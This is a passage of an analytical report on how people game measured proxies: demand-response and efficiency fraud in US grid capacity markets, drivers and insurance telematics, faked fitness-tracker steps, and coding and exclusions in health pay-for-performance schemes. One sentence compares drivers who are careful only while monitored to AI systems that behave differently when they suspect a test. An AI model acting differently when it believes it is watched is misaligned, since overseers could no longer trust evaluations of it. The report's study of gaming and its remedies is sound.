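Philip Mango set up Ketchup Caddy to sell a car accessory. In 2018 he and a programmer friend, Todd Meinershagen, turned the company into a demand response business in the territory of MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024), Meinershagen wrote software that copied customers' data from the website of Ameren Illinois, a utility. Ketchup Caddy then registered some of those customers with MISO as able to cut their electricity use in an emergency. Mango testified that he had not contacted any of them before the first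 auction.

At the time, MISO accepted a "mock test", which was evidence on paper that a customer could reduce its load. Meinershagen searched the meter data for times when a customer's use had happened to fall for an hour or two, and graphed them. The readings were real, but the drops were ordinary variation. Ketchup Caddy supported a false registration by presenting them as evidence that the customer could respond to an emergency.

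Ketchup Caddy sold 211 MW in the 2019 auction, 303 MW in 2020 and 372 MW in 2021. MISO removed it from the market in October 2021, after an anonymous tip led to an investigation. Meinershagen settled and returned $525,452. In December 2024 FERC fined the company $25 million and Mango $1.5 million, and ordered Mango to return $506,502. Neither the company nor Mango had responded to the charges, so FERC treated the facts as admitted. Much of the evidence is Mango's own testimony.

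Voltus, a much larger aggregator, had many real customers but also included sites that had signed nothing. In the 2017 auction, ten such sites made up about 8% of the 227 MW it sold, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025). One of them later told Voltus that its facilities "cannot reduce power at all". Voltus still sold 5 MW on its behalf again the following year, and received $20,987 for the site over the two years. It also registered some of its real customers for larger cuts than they had agreed to make. A contractor who managed the registrations warned the chief executive, Gregg Dixon, that this went against the spirit of the rules. According to the contractor, Dixon responded by questioning whether the contractor was suited to a start-up.

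The settlement also records facts in Voltus's favour. A MISO employee had confirmed that Voltus would not have to prove it had a contract when it registered a customer. MISO let sellers swap one resource for another after the auction, and Voltus testified that it meant to replace the unsigned sites or report them as unavailable. If MISO had called on those sites and they had failed to respond, Voltus would have lost its payments and owed penalties. In January 2025, Voltus agreed to return $7.1 million and pay a $10.9 million penalty, while Dixon agreed to pay $1 million and leave the board. Both accepted the facts without admitting or denying a violation.

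In both cases the sellers used data from the utility's meters to register customers. But the capacity payments were for being available to cut electricity use, so MISO could make them without any meter reading that showed a customer had done so.

### Savings from other companies' light bulbs

The largest case did not depend on customers' meter readings. The grid operators PJM and MISO let companies sell energy efficiency as capacity, because equipment such as LED bulbs and heat pump water heaters lowers demand continuously. Under PJM's rules, a saving counts only if PJM's demand forecast does not already include it.

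American Efficient, a company in Durham, North Carolina, began selling such savings to PJM in 2014. According to Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter, FERC found that the company paid manufacturers, distributors and retailers for data on their product sales, and used those sales to claim the savings. FERC also found that the company installed none of the products and had no contracts with the people who bought them. PJM paid it about $466 million for capacity, plus $27 million for "overperformance" during a winter storm in 2022. MISO paid it $15.5 million before disqualifying it in 2021.

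The bulbs were real, and the people who installed them presumably used less electricity. FERC objects that American Efficient neither caused the savings nor had the right to sell them. Whether it caused them is another baseline problem. If shops would have sold the same bulbs without the company's payments, PJM spent hundreds of millions of dollars on savings it would have got for free.

American Efficient denies wrongdoing, according to E&E News' *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine*. The company argued that its contracts with manufacturers and shops gave it the right to the savings. FERC rejected this argument and in April 2026 ordered the company to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million plus interest.

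The company had already sued FERC in January 2025, arguing that the agency's penalty process violated its right to a jury trial. Bloomberg Law's *FERC Can Continue Penalties Proceeding Against Energy Company* (2025) reported that a federal judge refused to halt the process that November. If the company does not pay, FERC has to sue it in federal court, which would consider the facts anew. In July 2026 American Efficient filed for bankruptcy with estimated liabilities of between $1 billion and $10 billion, according to Law360's *NC Energy Efficiency Aggregator Hits Ch. 11 After $1B Penalty*. FERC's detailed findings of fraud had not gone through a trial by then, so for now the fraud remains an allegation.

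### Which remedies would have worked?

Updating the baseline more often would have limited the losses in Maine. Lincoln had a few days without accepted offers, so its baseline changed nine times, falling from 19.39 MW to 17.73 MW. That removed about half of the inflation, although a new generator that the mill began testing in November may explain part of the fall. ISO New England proposed raising the minimum offer, so that it would accept offers less often and update baselines more regularly. However, honest customers would be paid on fewer days, and baselines may fall for those who often cut their use.

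MISO has focused on tests. From 2019, its rules required a seller either to run a real test, in which customers cut their use, or to accept a higher penalty for failing in an emergency. This left a gap, because a seller who expects no emergency has little reason to avoid the higher penalty. Ketchup Caddy sold more capacity in each of the next two auctions, though it had no customers who could have taken a test.

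MISO later asked FERC to approve stricter testing to prevent fraud. RTO Insider's *MISO Tries to Ward Off DR Fraud with New Testing Regime* reported that the market's independent monitor had been circulating a picture of an empty field. A data centre that sold capacity in the 2024 auction was supposed to be there. FERC accepted the new rules in November 2025, according to Jill Drum in Troutman Energy Report. The rules make it harder to get a waiver from real tests and tighten the tests for customers who promise to drop to a fixed level of use. A closed factory could keep that promise by doing nothing if it weren't properly tested.

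A real test should expose an empty field or a customer who never signed up, but Enerwise passed one with equipment that did not work reliably. The stadium authority had two backup generators that could shut down if they ran at the same time, and Enerwise had sold the output of both. Enerwise sent an engineer to set up a one-time workaround so that both would run for PJM's test in August 2009, and they did. PJM's rules let aggregators schedule their own tests, and Enerwise would have had less time to prepare if PJM had picked the hour without warning.

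Tests also don't detect an inflated baseline. The mill in the worked example would pass a test at any time, because it normally draws 6 MW, already 4 MW below its baseline.

An honest factory loses some production during a real test. PJM's 2009 tests lasted an hour, and participants received no payment for the energy they saved, though they still received their annual capacity payment. It is unclear how much false capacity MISO's new tests have removed, or how many genuine customers have left because of them.

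An easier check is to ask for proof that customers signed up. Since October 2021, MISO has required aggregators to upload the signature pages of their agreements with customers. This is little work for an honest company, and it would have blocked Ketchup Caddy unless it forged signatures. It would not have stopped Voltus from overstating how much its real customers could cut their electricity use.

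Heavy penalties help only if the firm can pay them. Enerwise's penalty was nearly 38 times the profit it returned, which should deter a company that expects to stay in business. Linde, a large industrial gas company, agreed in 2024 to return $48.5 million and pay another $10.5 million over its part in a MISO demand response programme. But Lincoln and American Efficient both went bankrupt, and the Maine consultancy settled for less than a tenth of its original fine.

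A grid operator can also stop paying for energy efficiency altogether, as critics of these payments would like. This stops false claims by removing the payment they are meant to win. It makes most sense where the savings would happen anyway, as they may when efficient bulbs are already what most shoppers buy. But companies that really do persuade people to replace old equipment would lose the payment too.

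## Do drivers and policyholders game the sensors that set their premiums?

Many car insurers offer to base part of a customer's premium on how they drive, as recorded by a device or phone app. The insurer computes a score from the recordings and uses it as a proxy for the driver's risk of an accident.

The best evidence suggests that many drivers actually drive more safely while the device is recording. At one American insurer, drivers filed about 30% fewer claims while monitored than afterwards. There are few documented cases of outright cheating, and no reliable estimate of how common it is.

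### How driving becomes a discount

The industry calls this telematics insurance. The recordings can include speed, location, lane changes and left turns, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2021), but a price may depend on only a few of them. Progressive, a large American insurer, uses six factors, listed in *Snapshot Program Details*: hard braking, fast starts, minutes driven, minutes driven between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends, the regularity of trips and, for customers who use the app, time spent with the phone in hand. A hard brake is a loss of about 7 mph or more within a second. A driver who brakes evenly from 35 mph to a stop in five seconds just reaches that threshold.

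New customers usually get a small discount for enrolling, and their driving score then changes the price when they renew. The score only approximates risk. A driver who speeds through a light as it turns red avoids braking hard, so the device correctly records a smoother trip even though the driving was more dangerous.

The type of device determines what else the driver can influence. A technician wires a fitted box into the car, so the driver has few ways to interfere, although a signal blocker can stop the box from reporting. A plug-in device goes into a socket under the steering column, and the driver can pull it out before a fast trip, but it logs each disconnection. Under Progressive's *Snapshot® Plug-in Device Terms and Conditions* (2022), a customer can lose the discount for a suspicious pattern, and in some states faces a surcharge. Neither the fitted box nor the plug-in device shows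 who is driving.

A phone is the cheapest option and can detect a driver who is texting, but it moves independently of the car, and the driver can leave it at home. *Telematics in Insurance* (Qi, Woolway and colleagues, 2025), a review with two authors at a British insurer, explains that phones also make errors when nobody is cheating. A phone loose in a cupholder may record a sharp corner as a gentle one, while a phone on the seat may record a bumpy road as a series of harsh manoeuvres. Some programmes add a tag fixed to the vehicle, which helps link the phone to the car.

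Progressive's app lets customers pause the monitoring and correct trips it wrongly recorded as driving, according to ValuePenguin's *Progressive Snapshot Review*. Cyclists need the correction feature, but a driver could also use it to claim they weren't driving on a trip they drove badly, or could correct only the mistakes that raise their premium. Progressive counts the pauses and moves customers who pause too often to the plug-in device.

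### Safer drivers, or safer driving?

Monitored drivers have fewer accidents than other customers. Monitoring may make them safer, but careful drivers also have more to gain from enrolling. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) separated the two effects using records from more than a million customers of one large American insurer in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

The insurer invited new customers to plug in a device for up to six months. It told them that high mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking would count against them, but not how it would calculate the discount. The device could beep when it recorded one of these. Customers who enrolled got an average of 4.6% off their first premium, and those who finished got an average of about 7% off later premiums. Between 10% and 20% of new customers completed the programme.

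Jin and Vasserman followed the same drivers after the device was gone, when any extra effort made for it should stop but natural carefulness should continue. They also subtracted the change in claims among customers who had never enrolled, the same method as in the Ghanaian meter study.

On this comparison, drivers filed 0.009 fewer claims per six-month period while monitored than afterwards, a 23% reduction. The device was in the car for an average of 142 of the roughly 182 days, so monitoring for the whole period would have cut claims by 29.5%, which is the source of the 30% figure.

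During the first period, the monitored drivers filed on average 0.014 fewer claims than similar customers without a device. Changed behaviour accounts for 64% of that difference (0.009 claims), and the other 36% comes from safer people choosing to enrol.

The claims are useful evidence because they don't come from the device. A driver who unplugged it before every reckless trip would get a better score but crash as often as before. Customers can keep some accidents from their insurer, but Jin and Vasserman used liability claims, which involve another party and are harder to hide. The fall in claims therefore suggests a real reduction in risk, at least while the device was in use.

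Jin and Vasserman's study does not show how drivers reduced the risk. They may have driven more carefully or used the car less. The study also could not separate the effect of the discount from the effect of being watched, and drivers who volunteer to be monitored may find it easier than others to change how they drive.

### When the device comes out

Drivers stopped taking extra care when the monitoring ended, but the insurer applied the resulting discount to all later premiums. A price based on a short monitoring period can therefore keep rewarding customers for careful driving after they have stopped doing it. The Maine paper mills exploited a similar weakness in their five-day baselines, and the same weakness arises with AI systems that behave differently when they suspect a test.

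Suppose a driver normally costs the insurer $500 a year in claims but would cost only $350 if they always drove as they do while monitored. An insurer that based the price on $350 would lose $150 in each later year. If every driver's risk falls by 30% during monitoring, the insurer can correct for this by checking what past customers cost afterward and scaling prices up to match. A riskier driver who normally costs $700 would show up as $490, still above the first driver's $350. But if the riskier driver halves their risk while monitored, both show up as $350 and the insurer can't tell who is riskier.

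Jin and Vasserman looked for differences of this kind between groups of drivers and found no systematic ones. Although people drove more carefully while monitored, their scores still helped predict their claims after monitoring ended. In the following period, the fifth of drivers with the best scores filed 60% fewer claims than customers who had never enrolled, and the fifth with the worst scores filed 40% more.

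Monitoring could also last as long as the policy, as it does in the newest version of Progressive's programme, where the insurer updates the price at every renewal for which it has enough data. This removes the unobserved years, but customers dislike being watched. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would give up $93 to avoid monitoring, which in their study lasted six months at most.

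It is unclear whether drivers would stay 30% safer for years. Qi and colleagues review a 56-week study in which financial incentives reduced speeding among taxi drivers, but speeding returned to its old level when the scheme ended. In another study, taxi drivers' behavior worsened again after the feedback stopped, but bus drivers' did not, perhaps because the bus drivers felt someone was still monitoring them.

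### Drivers changed their braking but not their mileage

Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, used daily sensor data from an American insurer to see which driving habits changed. About 40,000 of 135,000 new customers signed up for up to 26 weeks of monitoring. By the end, monitored drivers were braking hard 21% less often, but how far they drove had not changed significantly. The published version, *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, reports the same results.

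The difference fits the simple model from the start of this report. A driver can avoid hard braking by leaving a larger gap to the car in front, and the device beeps after each mistake. But driving fewer miles might mean finding another way to get to work. Soleymanian and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They also found larger improvements in states where premiums tend to be higher, which suggests that drivers were responding to the money as well as the beeps.

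These data cover only the time the device is installed. Drivers may have cut their mileage or started braking more gently on the first day, in which case the study understates the change. It also has no unmonitored group for comparison. Without accident records for the same drivers, it can't show whether fewer hard brakes meant fewer accidents.

Drivers could also game the discount by choosing when to stop being monitored. After 75 days, the insurer told them their updated discount, and from then on they could return the device and keep a discount based on their driving so far. About 15% of participants left in weeks 11 and 12, right after this news. A driver whose score had benefited from a few quiet weeks could gain by stopping before it fell, but leaving early reduced the discount, which made this less attractive.

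In the programme Jin and Vasserman studied, 27% of drivers who started didn't finish. Nearly all of them quit during a two-month grace period, when the insurer told them what discount to expect and didn't penalise them for leaving. The drivers who quit filed only 4% fewer claims than customers who had never enrolled, so they were not especially safe drivers. Progressive now adds a surcharge at renewal if a driver leaves after 45 days without having supplied enough data, so quitting because of a bad score can cost money.

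### How much outright cheating is there?

The usual examples of cheating come from the trade press. An undated Insurance Times article suggests that a customer could record a bus journey as driving, or leave the phone in a more cautious relative's car, but it gives no case of anyone doing either. Both would be staging, since the phone would correctly record a smooth trip that someone else drove. Qi and colleagues warn that drivers may switch off tracking to hide risky trips, but they don't estimate how many do.

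The claims about detection are no better supported. Penny Searles, who ran the telematics firm Wunelli, told Insurance Times that Wunelli's app could learn a person's driving style from the first couple of hundred miles and so notice a different driver. Carrot, a British telematics broker, said it was easy to tell when someone tampered with a box. Both companies were selling these systems, and neither gave an error rate.

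Carrot did find an older kind of cheating, in which customers gave a false address in an area with cheaper premiums. Premiums depend partly on where a customer keeps the car. When the company's engineers came to fit the box, they asked for a cup of tea to see whether the customer really lived there, and this exposed would-be fraudsters "on more than one occasion". Location data then revealed other customers who never went near their declared address. Carrot said the problem was bigger than it had expected but gave no figure. In these cases the sensor independently checked something that customers had previously just declared.

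Odd readings can also come from a loose phone or a weak GPS signal, so an insurer that treats every one as cheating would punish some honest customers. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, hears from drivers who believe incorrect scores raised their premiums or led insurers to cancel their policies.

### Faked steps

Some life and health insurers reward customers for exercise that a phone or wristband records. Faking is easier to study here because researchers can ask people to fake exercise data.

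In *Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior*, Saeb, Körding and Mohr (2015) gave 14 people a phone with software that judged once a second whether they were walking or sitting. The participants tried to make it detect walking while they sat, and sitting while they walked. They earned $2 for each success, and the phone beeped whenever the software was right, which helped them adjust. Most of those faking walking shook the phone, and some put it in a pocket and moved their legs. Four people never fooled the software, but most of the others fooled it more than 95% of the time at first.

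Each time someone fooled the software, the researchers added the faked movements to its training data and asked the person to try again. Cheating became harder with each round, and eventually everyone failed. To test whether these examples would also help with someone new, the researchers trained the software on 13 people and tested it on the faked movements of the 14th. With only normal movements in the training data, it was right 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. With faked movements included, it was right 84% of the time, and it recognised normal activity about as well as before. The study's summary gives a larger improvement, from 38% to 84%, but the 38% comes from software trained on one person.

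The 84% probably overstates how well the software would work against determined cheats, because the researchers measured it on recordings of people who had been trying to fool earlier versions. Nobody had practised against the final version, as a customer could at home.

The study also left out some of the easiest tricks, such as giving the phone to a friend or putting it in a clothes dryer. Saeb acknowledged in a university press release, *Nearly cheat-proof smartphone knows if you're faking activity* (2016), that the system can't recognise a tracker on a dog. Software can learn to tell shaking from walking, but a friend carrying the phone really is walking, so the insurer would have to check who has it. Insurers face the same problem when a driver leaves a phone in someone else's car.

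RGA, a company that insures other insurers, ran a larger but less controlled test in 2016. About 1,000 employees, friends and relatives in 23 countries wore trackers for 12 weeks. Falkous (2017), in *Wearable Wellness*, reports that faked steps stood out because they came at unusual times of day and at unusual levels of activity. He doesn't say how many fakes the company caught or missed, and concludes that reliable detection needs much more work. Some people who swung their arms to add steps also raised their heart rates more than expected, so Falkous asks whether this was cheating at all. They had arguably exercised, which may be what the insurer wants to pay for.

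Even without cheating, differences between devices were large enough to affect rewards. One of the two main wristbands recorded about 8% more steps than the other. Someone with 9,500 steps on the lower-counting wristband would have about 10,260 on the other, and could reach a 10,000-step target just by choosing the one that counts more.

### Why cheating may be uncommon

Voluntary enrolment lets reckless drivers avoid monitoring. In Jin and Vasserman's study, customers who declined monitoring paid the same basic price as before, so reckless drivers had no need to fake anything. In the programme that Soleymanian and colleagues studied, a bad score could not raise the premium, and fewer than 1% of participants got no discount.

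The rewards for cheating were also modest. Participants there paid about $112 a month before discounts and received an average permanent discount of 12%, with a maximum of 25%. An average driver who cheated to reach the maximum would save about $15 more a month. That adds up over the years, but the driver would have to manipulate months of trips to get it, while braking more gently is easy and already earns part of the discount.

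Jin and Vasserman's results suggest that cheating was not widespread in the programme they studied. If many risky drivers had faked good scores, the scores would not have predicted later claims so well. A small number of cheats could still have gone unnoticed. The results also come from plug-in devices used from 2012 to 2016, and they are weak evidence about phone apps because a phone is easier to separate from the car.

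Some programmes are also losing the conditions that discourage cheating. Progressive began raising prices for its riskiest participants, although it expected nearly 80% of drivers to earn a discount, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Progressive Snapshot 'Bombshell'*. Penalties for quitting prevent one form of selective counting, in which drivers with bad scores leave, but those drivers may cheat instead. A young British driver who could lose a policy over a score has more reason to cheat than someone hoping for 7% off. If most drivers enrolled, insurers might also charge more to those who refused, so staying out would no longer be free.

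Insurers could test for some of this cheaply by comparing the miles an app records with the car's odometer. A large shortfall would suggest that the driver had deliberately left the phone at home or told the app that someone else was driving, though a forgotten phone or a real second driver could also explain it. The comparison would work less well against someone who also records bus journeys, because those add back some of the missing miles.

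## What happened when doctors and hospitals were paid by recorded performance?

A tracker in a car records hard braking even if the driver doesn't want it to. Health services that pay for performance also use a computer to calculate the score, but the computer works from records written by the doctors, hospitals and insurers being measured. An illness counts only if someone enters a code for it, and a doctor can exclude a patient from the calculation by entering a reason.

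British family doctors probably excluded a small number of patients from their scores to earn more. At American hospitals, a longer claim form accounted for about half of a much-praised fall in readmissions, without anyone having to cheat. The most expensive case is Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers earn more for members whose records show more illness. Extra diagnoses in that program will add an estimated $22 billion to US government spending in 2026.

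### How British practices earned their points

In 2004 the UK's National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays general practices (groups of family doctors, usually about four) for meeting targets. *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008) reports that an average practice could earn around £130,000 in 2005–06 by meeting every target, and that the scheme raised doctors' incomes by about a quarter.

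Roughly half of the money depended on clinical indicators, such as the share of heart disease patients whose blood pressure was under control. For each one, the computer worked out

achievement = patients who meet the target ÷ (patients with the disease − excluded patients)

A practice earned no points at 25% or below. Above that, its points rose in a straight line to the maximum at an upper threshold of 50% to 90%, depending on the indicator.

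British practices could exclude a patient from their performance figures if the patient refused treatment, was terminally ill, could not tolerate the drug, had only just registered, or had ignored three invitations to a check-up. The rule protected patients as well as doctors' incomes, because a doctor could respect a refusal without losing money. *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2012) points to a Californian scheme under which some practices forced out patients who didn't follow medical advice.

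Suppose a practice has 200 patients with heart disease, and 130 of them have a blood pressure of 150/90 or lower. Its achievement is 130 ÷ 200 = 65%. This indicator was worth up to 19 points and had an upper threshold of 70%, so the practice earns 19 × (65 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25) = 16.9 points. At £124.60 a point, the average price in 2005–06, that comes to about £2,104.

Now the practice excludes 15 patients with high blood pressure. Its achievement rises to 130 ÷ 185 = 70.3%, which earns all 19 points, or £2,367, although nobody's blood pressure has changed. To earn the same extra £263 through treatment, the practice would have to bring ten more patients' blood pressure under control.

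The practice gets the same score whatever its reason for excluding those 15 patients. If they all refused treatment or were too frail for it, the exclusions did what the scheme's designers intended. If the practice picked them because their blood pressure was high and then looked for a reason to exclude them, this is selective counting. If it made the reason up, it is also record falsification.

### Did practices game their exclusions?

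Tim Doran and colleagues examined 8,105 English practices in 2005–06 and found that the median practice excluded 5.3% of patients, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (2008). They estimated that exclusions accounted for 1.5% of the scheme's total cost and concluded that fears of widespread abuse "appear to be unfounded".

Gravelle and colleagues looked for gaming among practices that had missed targets. Excluding another patient can raise a practice's pay only if the practice is below the upper threshold. After the scheme's first year, every practice knew which targets it had missed, and the payment per point then rose from £70 to £124.60. If practices were gaming, those that had missed a target should have excluded more patients from it in the second year.

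Among 916 Scottish practices, those that had fallen short of the upper threshold excluded an average of 8.55% of patients the next year. Gravelle and colleagues estimate that these practices would have excluded 7.25% if they had already been above the threshold. The difference of 1.3 percentage points is about one in seven of their exclusions, although the paper's abstract gives a smaller excess of 0.87 points.

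A practice with many very ill patients might miss its targets and also have more patients it ought to exclude. Gravelle and colleagues therefore adjusted for local illness, poverty and ethnicity. They also compared different indicators within the same practice, which roughly halved the effect. Doran and colleagues later found the same pattern in England, where the strongest predictor of a high exclusion rate in 2008–09 was having missed full payment on an indicator the year before.

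The two sets of findings are compatible. Practices had missed the threshold in only about a quarter of the Scottish cases, so an excess of 1.3 points in those cases raises the overall rate by roughly a third of a point. Gaming on that scale would hardly show in a national median, and it would cost little.

The excess may also have an innocent explanation. Doran and colleagues note that a practice well above its target has no reason to document every refusal. But a practice that has just missed its target has good reason to search its files for patients it could have excluded all along, and each of those exclusions would be legitimate. Some deliberate gaming still seems likely, because the excess appears where exclusions raise pay, but practice-level totals cannot show whether any particular exclusion was justified.

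Data on the excluded patients also don't show whether practices were gaming their scores. *Exclusion of patients from quality measurement of diabetes care in the UK* found that in 23 London practices, excluded patients with diabetes were less likely than others to reach their treatment targets. A practice seeking a better score would exclude such patients, but so would a doctor who judged them too ill for the treatment.

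Practices could also alter the list of patients with the disease. A practice below the threshold earned more if it shortened the list, and one above the threshold earned more if it lengthened it. Gravelle and colleagues estimated that practices that had passed their thresholds reported 3.5% more disease the next year than they otherwise would have. This evidence is weaker, because the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared diseases within the same practice.

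Most practices also did more than the scheme paid for. Those above the upper threshold in 2005–06 could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing money. Gravelle and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors cared about their patients as well as their income, though part of the surplus may have been a safety margin.

### Audits and dropped indicators

Local health authorities, then called primary care trusts, could audit patient records and investigate misuse. Reading the notes is the obvious way to tell a real refusal from an invented one, but the trusts did it unevenly. The trade magazine HSJ reported a National Audit Office finding that almost half of the trusts believed their checks on exclusions were not robust.

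The median exclusion rate fell from 5.3% at first to 4.5% by 2008–09, according to Roland (2016), which also notes that 1% of practices initially excluded more than 15% of their patients. Doran and colleagues think monitoring may have discouraged the worst misuse while missing smaller cases. There were no unmonitored practices to compare with, so nobody can say how much of the fall the audits caused.

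Another remedy was to drop indicators that attracted many exclusions, which ended the gaming but also the payment for doing the work. In 2008–09 exclusions raised payments to English practices by about £30.8 million, and two of the 62 clinical indicators accounted for more than a quarter of this. Exclusions from one of them, which paid doctors to assess how severe a patient's depression was, accounted for £4.5 million. Many doctors found this indicator unworkable, and an official advisory committee recommended its removal in 2011.

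*Mind the gap* (2008) proposed raising every upper threshold to 100% of the patients left after practices had excluded unsuitable ones. Practices would then earn more for every additional patient they treated. But a practice at 92%, which gained nothing by excluding another patient under the old thresholds, would now have a reason to do so. Scotland left the scheme in April 2016.

### How a longer claim form lowered readmission rates

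*The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Ody and Cutler, 2019) reports that about a fifth of hospital stays under Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people, are followed by another within 30 days. Some of these readmissions result from poor care. In March 2010 Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. Starting in October 2012, it cut payments to hospitals with too many readmissions after heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The maximum penalty began at 1% of a hospital's Medicare payments and later rose to 3%.

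A hospital with frail patients will see more of them return however good its care is. The programme therefore uses *risk adjustment*, which compares a hospital's results with those one would expect for patients like its own. A statistical model predicts each patient's chance of readmission from age, sex and the diagnoses on the previous year's claims. In simplified form,

adjusted rate = average rate × (actual readmissions ÷ predicted readmissions)

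Suppose the average rate is 20%, and 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients return. If the model predicts 200 returns, the adjusted rate is 20%. If the same patients' records list more illnesses, the model might predict 220, and the adjusted rate would fall to 18.2% even though the same 200 people returned.

Something very similar happened across the country. Until 2011, the electronic claim form had room for nine or ten diagnoses. The new version had room for 25. In November 2010, 81% of hospital stays listed nine or ten diagnoses. In January 2011, when Medicare encouraged hospitals to switch to the new form, 70% listed eleven or more.

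Readmission rates fell fastest around the same time, and most observers credited the penalties, according to Harvard Medical School's *Fewer Hospital Readmissions?*. Ibrahim and colleagues showed in 2018 that most of the decline came from patients looking riskier on paper, but they did not show why patients looked riskier. Ody, Msall and colleagues explained why by recalculating the risk scores with only the first nine diagnoses on each claim (*Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, 2019).

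When every diagnosis was included, readmissions in the 30 months before the first penalties fell 1.04 percentage points a year faster than before the law. Including only nine diagnoses reduced that difference by 48%, to 0.54 points a year. Over the 30 months, this amounts to a decline of 1.35 points beyond the earlier trend, from a starting rate of about 20.5%.

The programme may not have caused even this remainder. Readmissions also fell at hospitals that the penalties did not cover, and the covered hospitals improved by only 0.18 percentage points more, a difference that was not statistically significant. Within the covered hospitals, readmissions for the illnesses subject to penalties fell by 0.54 points more than readmissions for other illnesses. But readmissions for the other illnesses were already less common, so the same percentage fall would remove fewer points. A 10% fall takes two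 points off a rate of 20% and only one off a rate of 10%. When Ody and colleagues compared percentage changes instead, the difference between illnesses was no longer significant.

They accept that the programme may have done nothing, or that it may have improved care for all patients, including those it didn't target, by about half as much as people had thought. The second is quite possible, since a hospital that starts phoning heart patients after discharge may well phone its other patients too.

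The jump in diagnoses looks honest. It happened over about two months, just as the form changed. The share of stays with eight or fewer diagnoses hardly moved, though a hospital trying to make its patients look sicker could have added codes to those short lists at any time. The programme also ignored many diagnoses recorded only during the stay being judged, so a hospital had to have coded more at earlier visits to benefit. This safeguard made gaming harder, but it could not keep the new form from distorting the trend. Counting the same number of diagnoses before and after the change would have prevented that distortion.

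Hospitals may also have gamed the measure by changing where they treated returning patients. Ody and colleagues mention concerns that hospitals became less willing to readmit people and instead treated them in emergency departments or kept them under observation, neither of which counts as a readmission. If so, part of the remaining 1.35 points comes from return visits that weren't counted.

### Why private Medicare plans look for diagnoses

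Hospitals gained from extra diagnoses only indirectly, but in Medicare Advantage a diagnosis can raise the payment itself. Older Americans can choose one of these private plans instead of traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers for each service. About 35 million people had chosen one by 2025. For each member, the government pays the plan a fixed amount multiplied by a risk score, which can rise with the member's diagnoses, so that insurers don't lose money by enrolling sick people.

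The score's formula comes from traditional Medicare, where most payments to doctors don't depend on diagnoses, so doctors may leave some out. Suppose 1,000 people in traditional Medicare cost an average of $12,000 a year and have an average score of 1.00. They all move to a private plan that records their illnesses more thoroughly, and their average score rises to 1.10. Even if every added diagnosis is true, the plan receives an average of $13,200 a year per person, or $1.2 million more in total, for people who are no sicker than before.

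Private plans might attract sicker or healthier people than traditional Medicare, so comparing scores in the two systems would not reveal the extra coding. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) instead examined how risk scores across the whole older population changed as private plans gained market share. People keep their illnesses when they switch to a private plan, so switching alone should not raise the population's scores. Yet scores rose, and declining health did not explain the increase. Geruso and Layton estimate that private plans' members have scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare.

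The gap was widest where insurers and doctors belonged to the same organisation. An insurer profits from thorough coding, but an independent doctor has to record the codes, so common ownership makes it easier for the insurer to get them. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025), a separate estimate using 2014 data, found average inflation of 8.4%, with a range of 3.4% to 12.7% among the eight largest insurers.

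### The $22 billion estimate and the insurers' reply

The main figures in the current dispute come from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that private plan members' scores will be about 10% higher in 2026 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. By law, the government must cut private plans' scores by at least 5.9%, and a 5.9% cut lowers the average in the example above from 1.10 to about 1.035. MedPAC estimates that actual scores will still be about 4% too high after the cut, at a cost of $22 billion.

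MedPAC attributes another $57 billion to favourable selection: plans tend to attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict, such as those who dislike going to the doctor. Selection raises payments without anyone recording an extra diagnosis, and it can happen without any effort by the insurer. The two amounts, after a small offset, add up to MedPAC's total of $76 billion in extra spending, or 14%.

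Insurers and their allies dispute the coding figure. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo from the Better Medicare Alliance, cites a study by leaders of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. The study put the extra coding at 1.5% to 2%, compared with MedPAC's earlier estimate of 10%. That 10% came from MedPAC's 2025 report and was what remained after the 5.9% cut, but the comparable figure in the report MedPAC released on the day of the memo was 4%. If the CMS leaders' estimate also allows for the cut, the two estimates differ by about two percentage points, which is still roughly $10 billion a year.

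AHIP, the insurers' trade association, made a weaker argument in *CMS effectively rebuts MedPAC estimates on coding intensity in Medicare* (2025). It treated CMS's decision to keep the cut at the legal minimum as a rebuttal of MedPAC. CMS has never set the cut above the minimum, so the decision is weak evidence about how much extra coding there is.

MedPAC's method compares people with similar demographics and, as MedPAC (2026) acknowledges, attributes the whole remaining difference in scores to coding. If private plans' members really are sicker than their counterparts, the estimate is too high.

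MedPAC checked its estimate of the total overpayment against the prices that plans bid for covering their members. Before any adjustment, the bids for 2026 imply that plans spend 28% less on medical care than traditional Medicare would. Recent studies found savings of only 12% to 16%. When MedPAC adjusts for coding and selection, the implied saving drops to 18%, much closer to what the studies found. This supports a large overpayment, but it can't show how much of it comes from coding.

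MedPAC lists both fraudulent diagnoses and more complete record-keeping as causes of the gap, and says the two often cannot be separated with the available data, so none of these figures measures fraud.

### Cuts, new formulas and audits

The 5.9% cut is simple, and insurers cannot avoid it by changing how they code, but it is the same for every plan. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding raised scores by less than the cut, so those plans lost money on the adjustment. Eight organisations had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's and kept most of the gain. A uniform cut gives a careful insurer a reason to start coding more.

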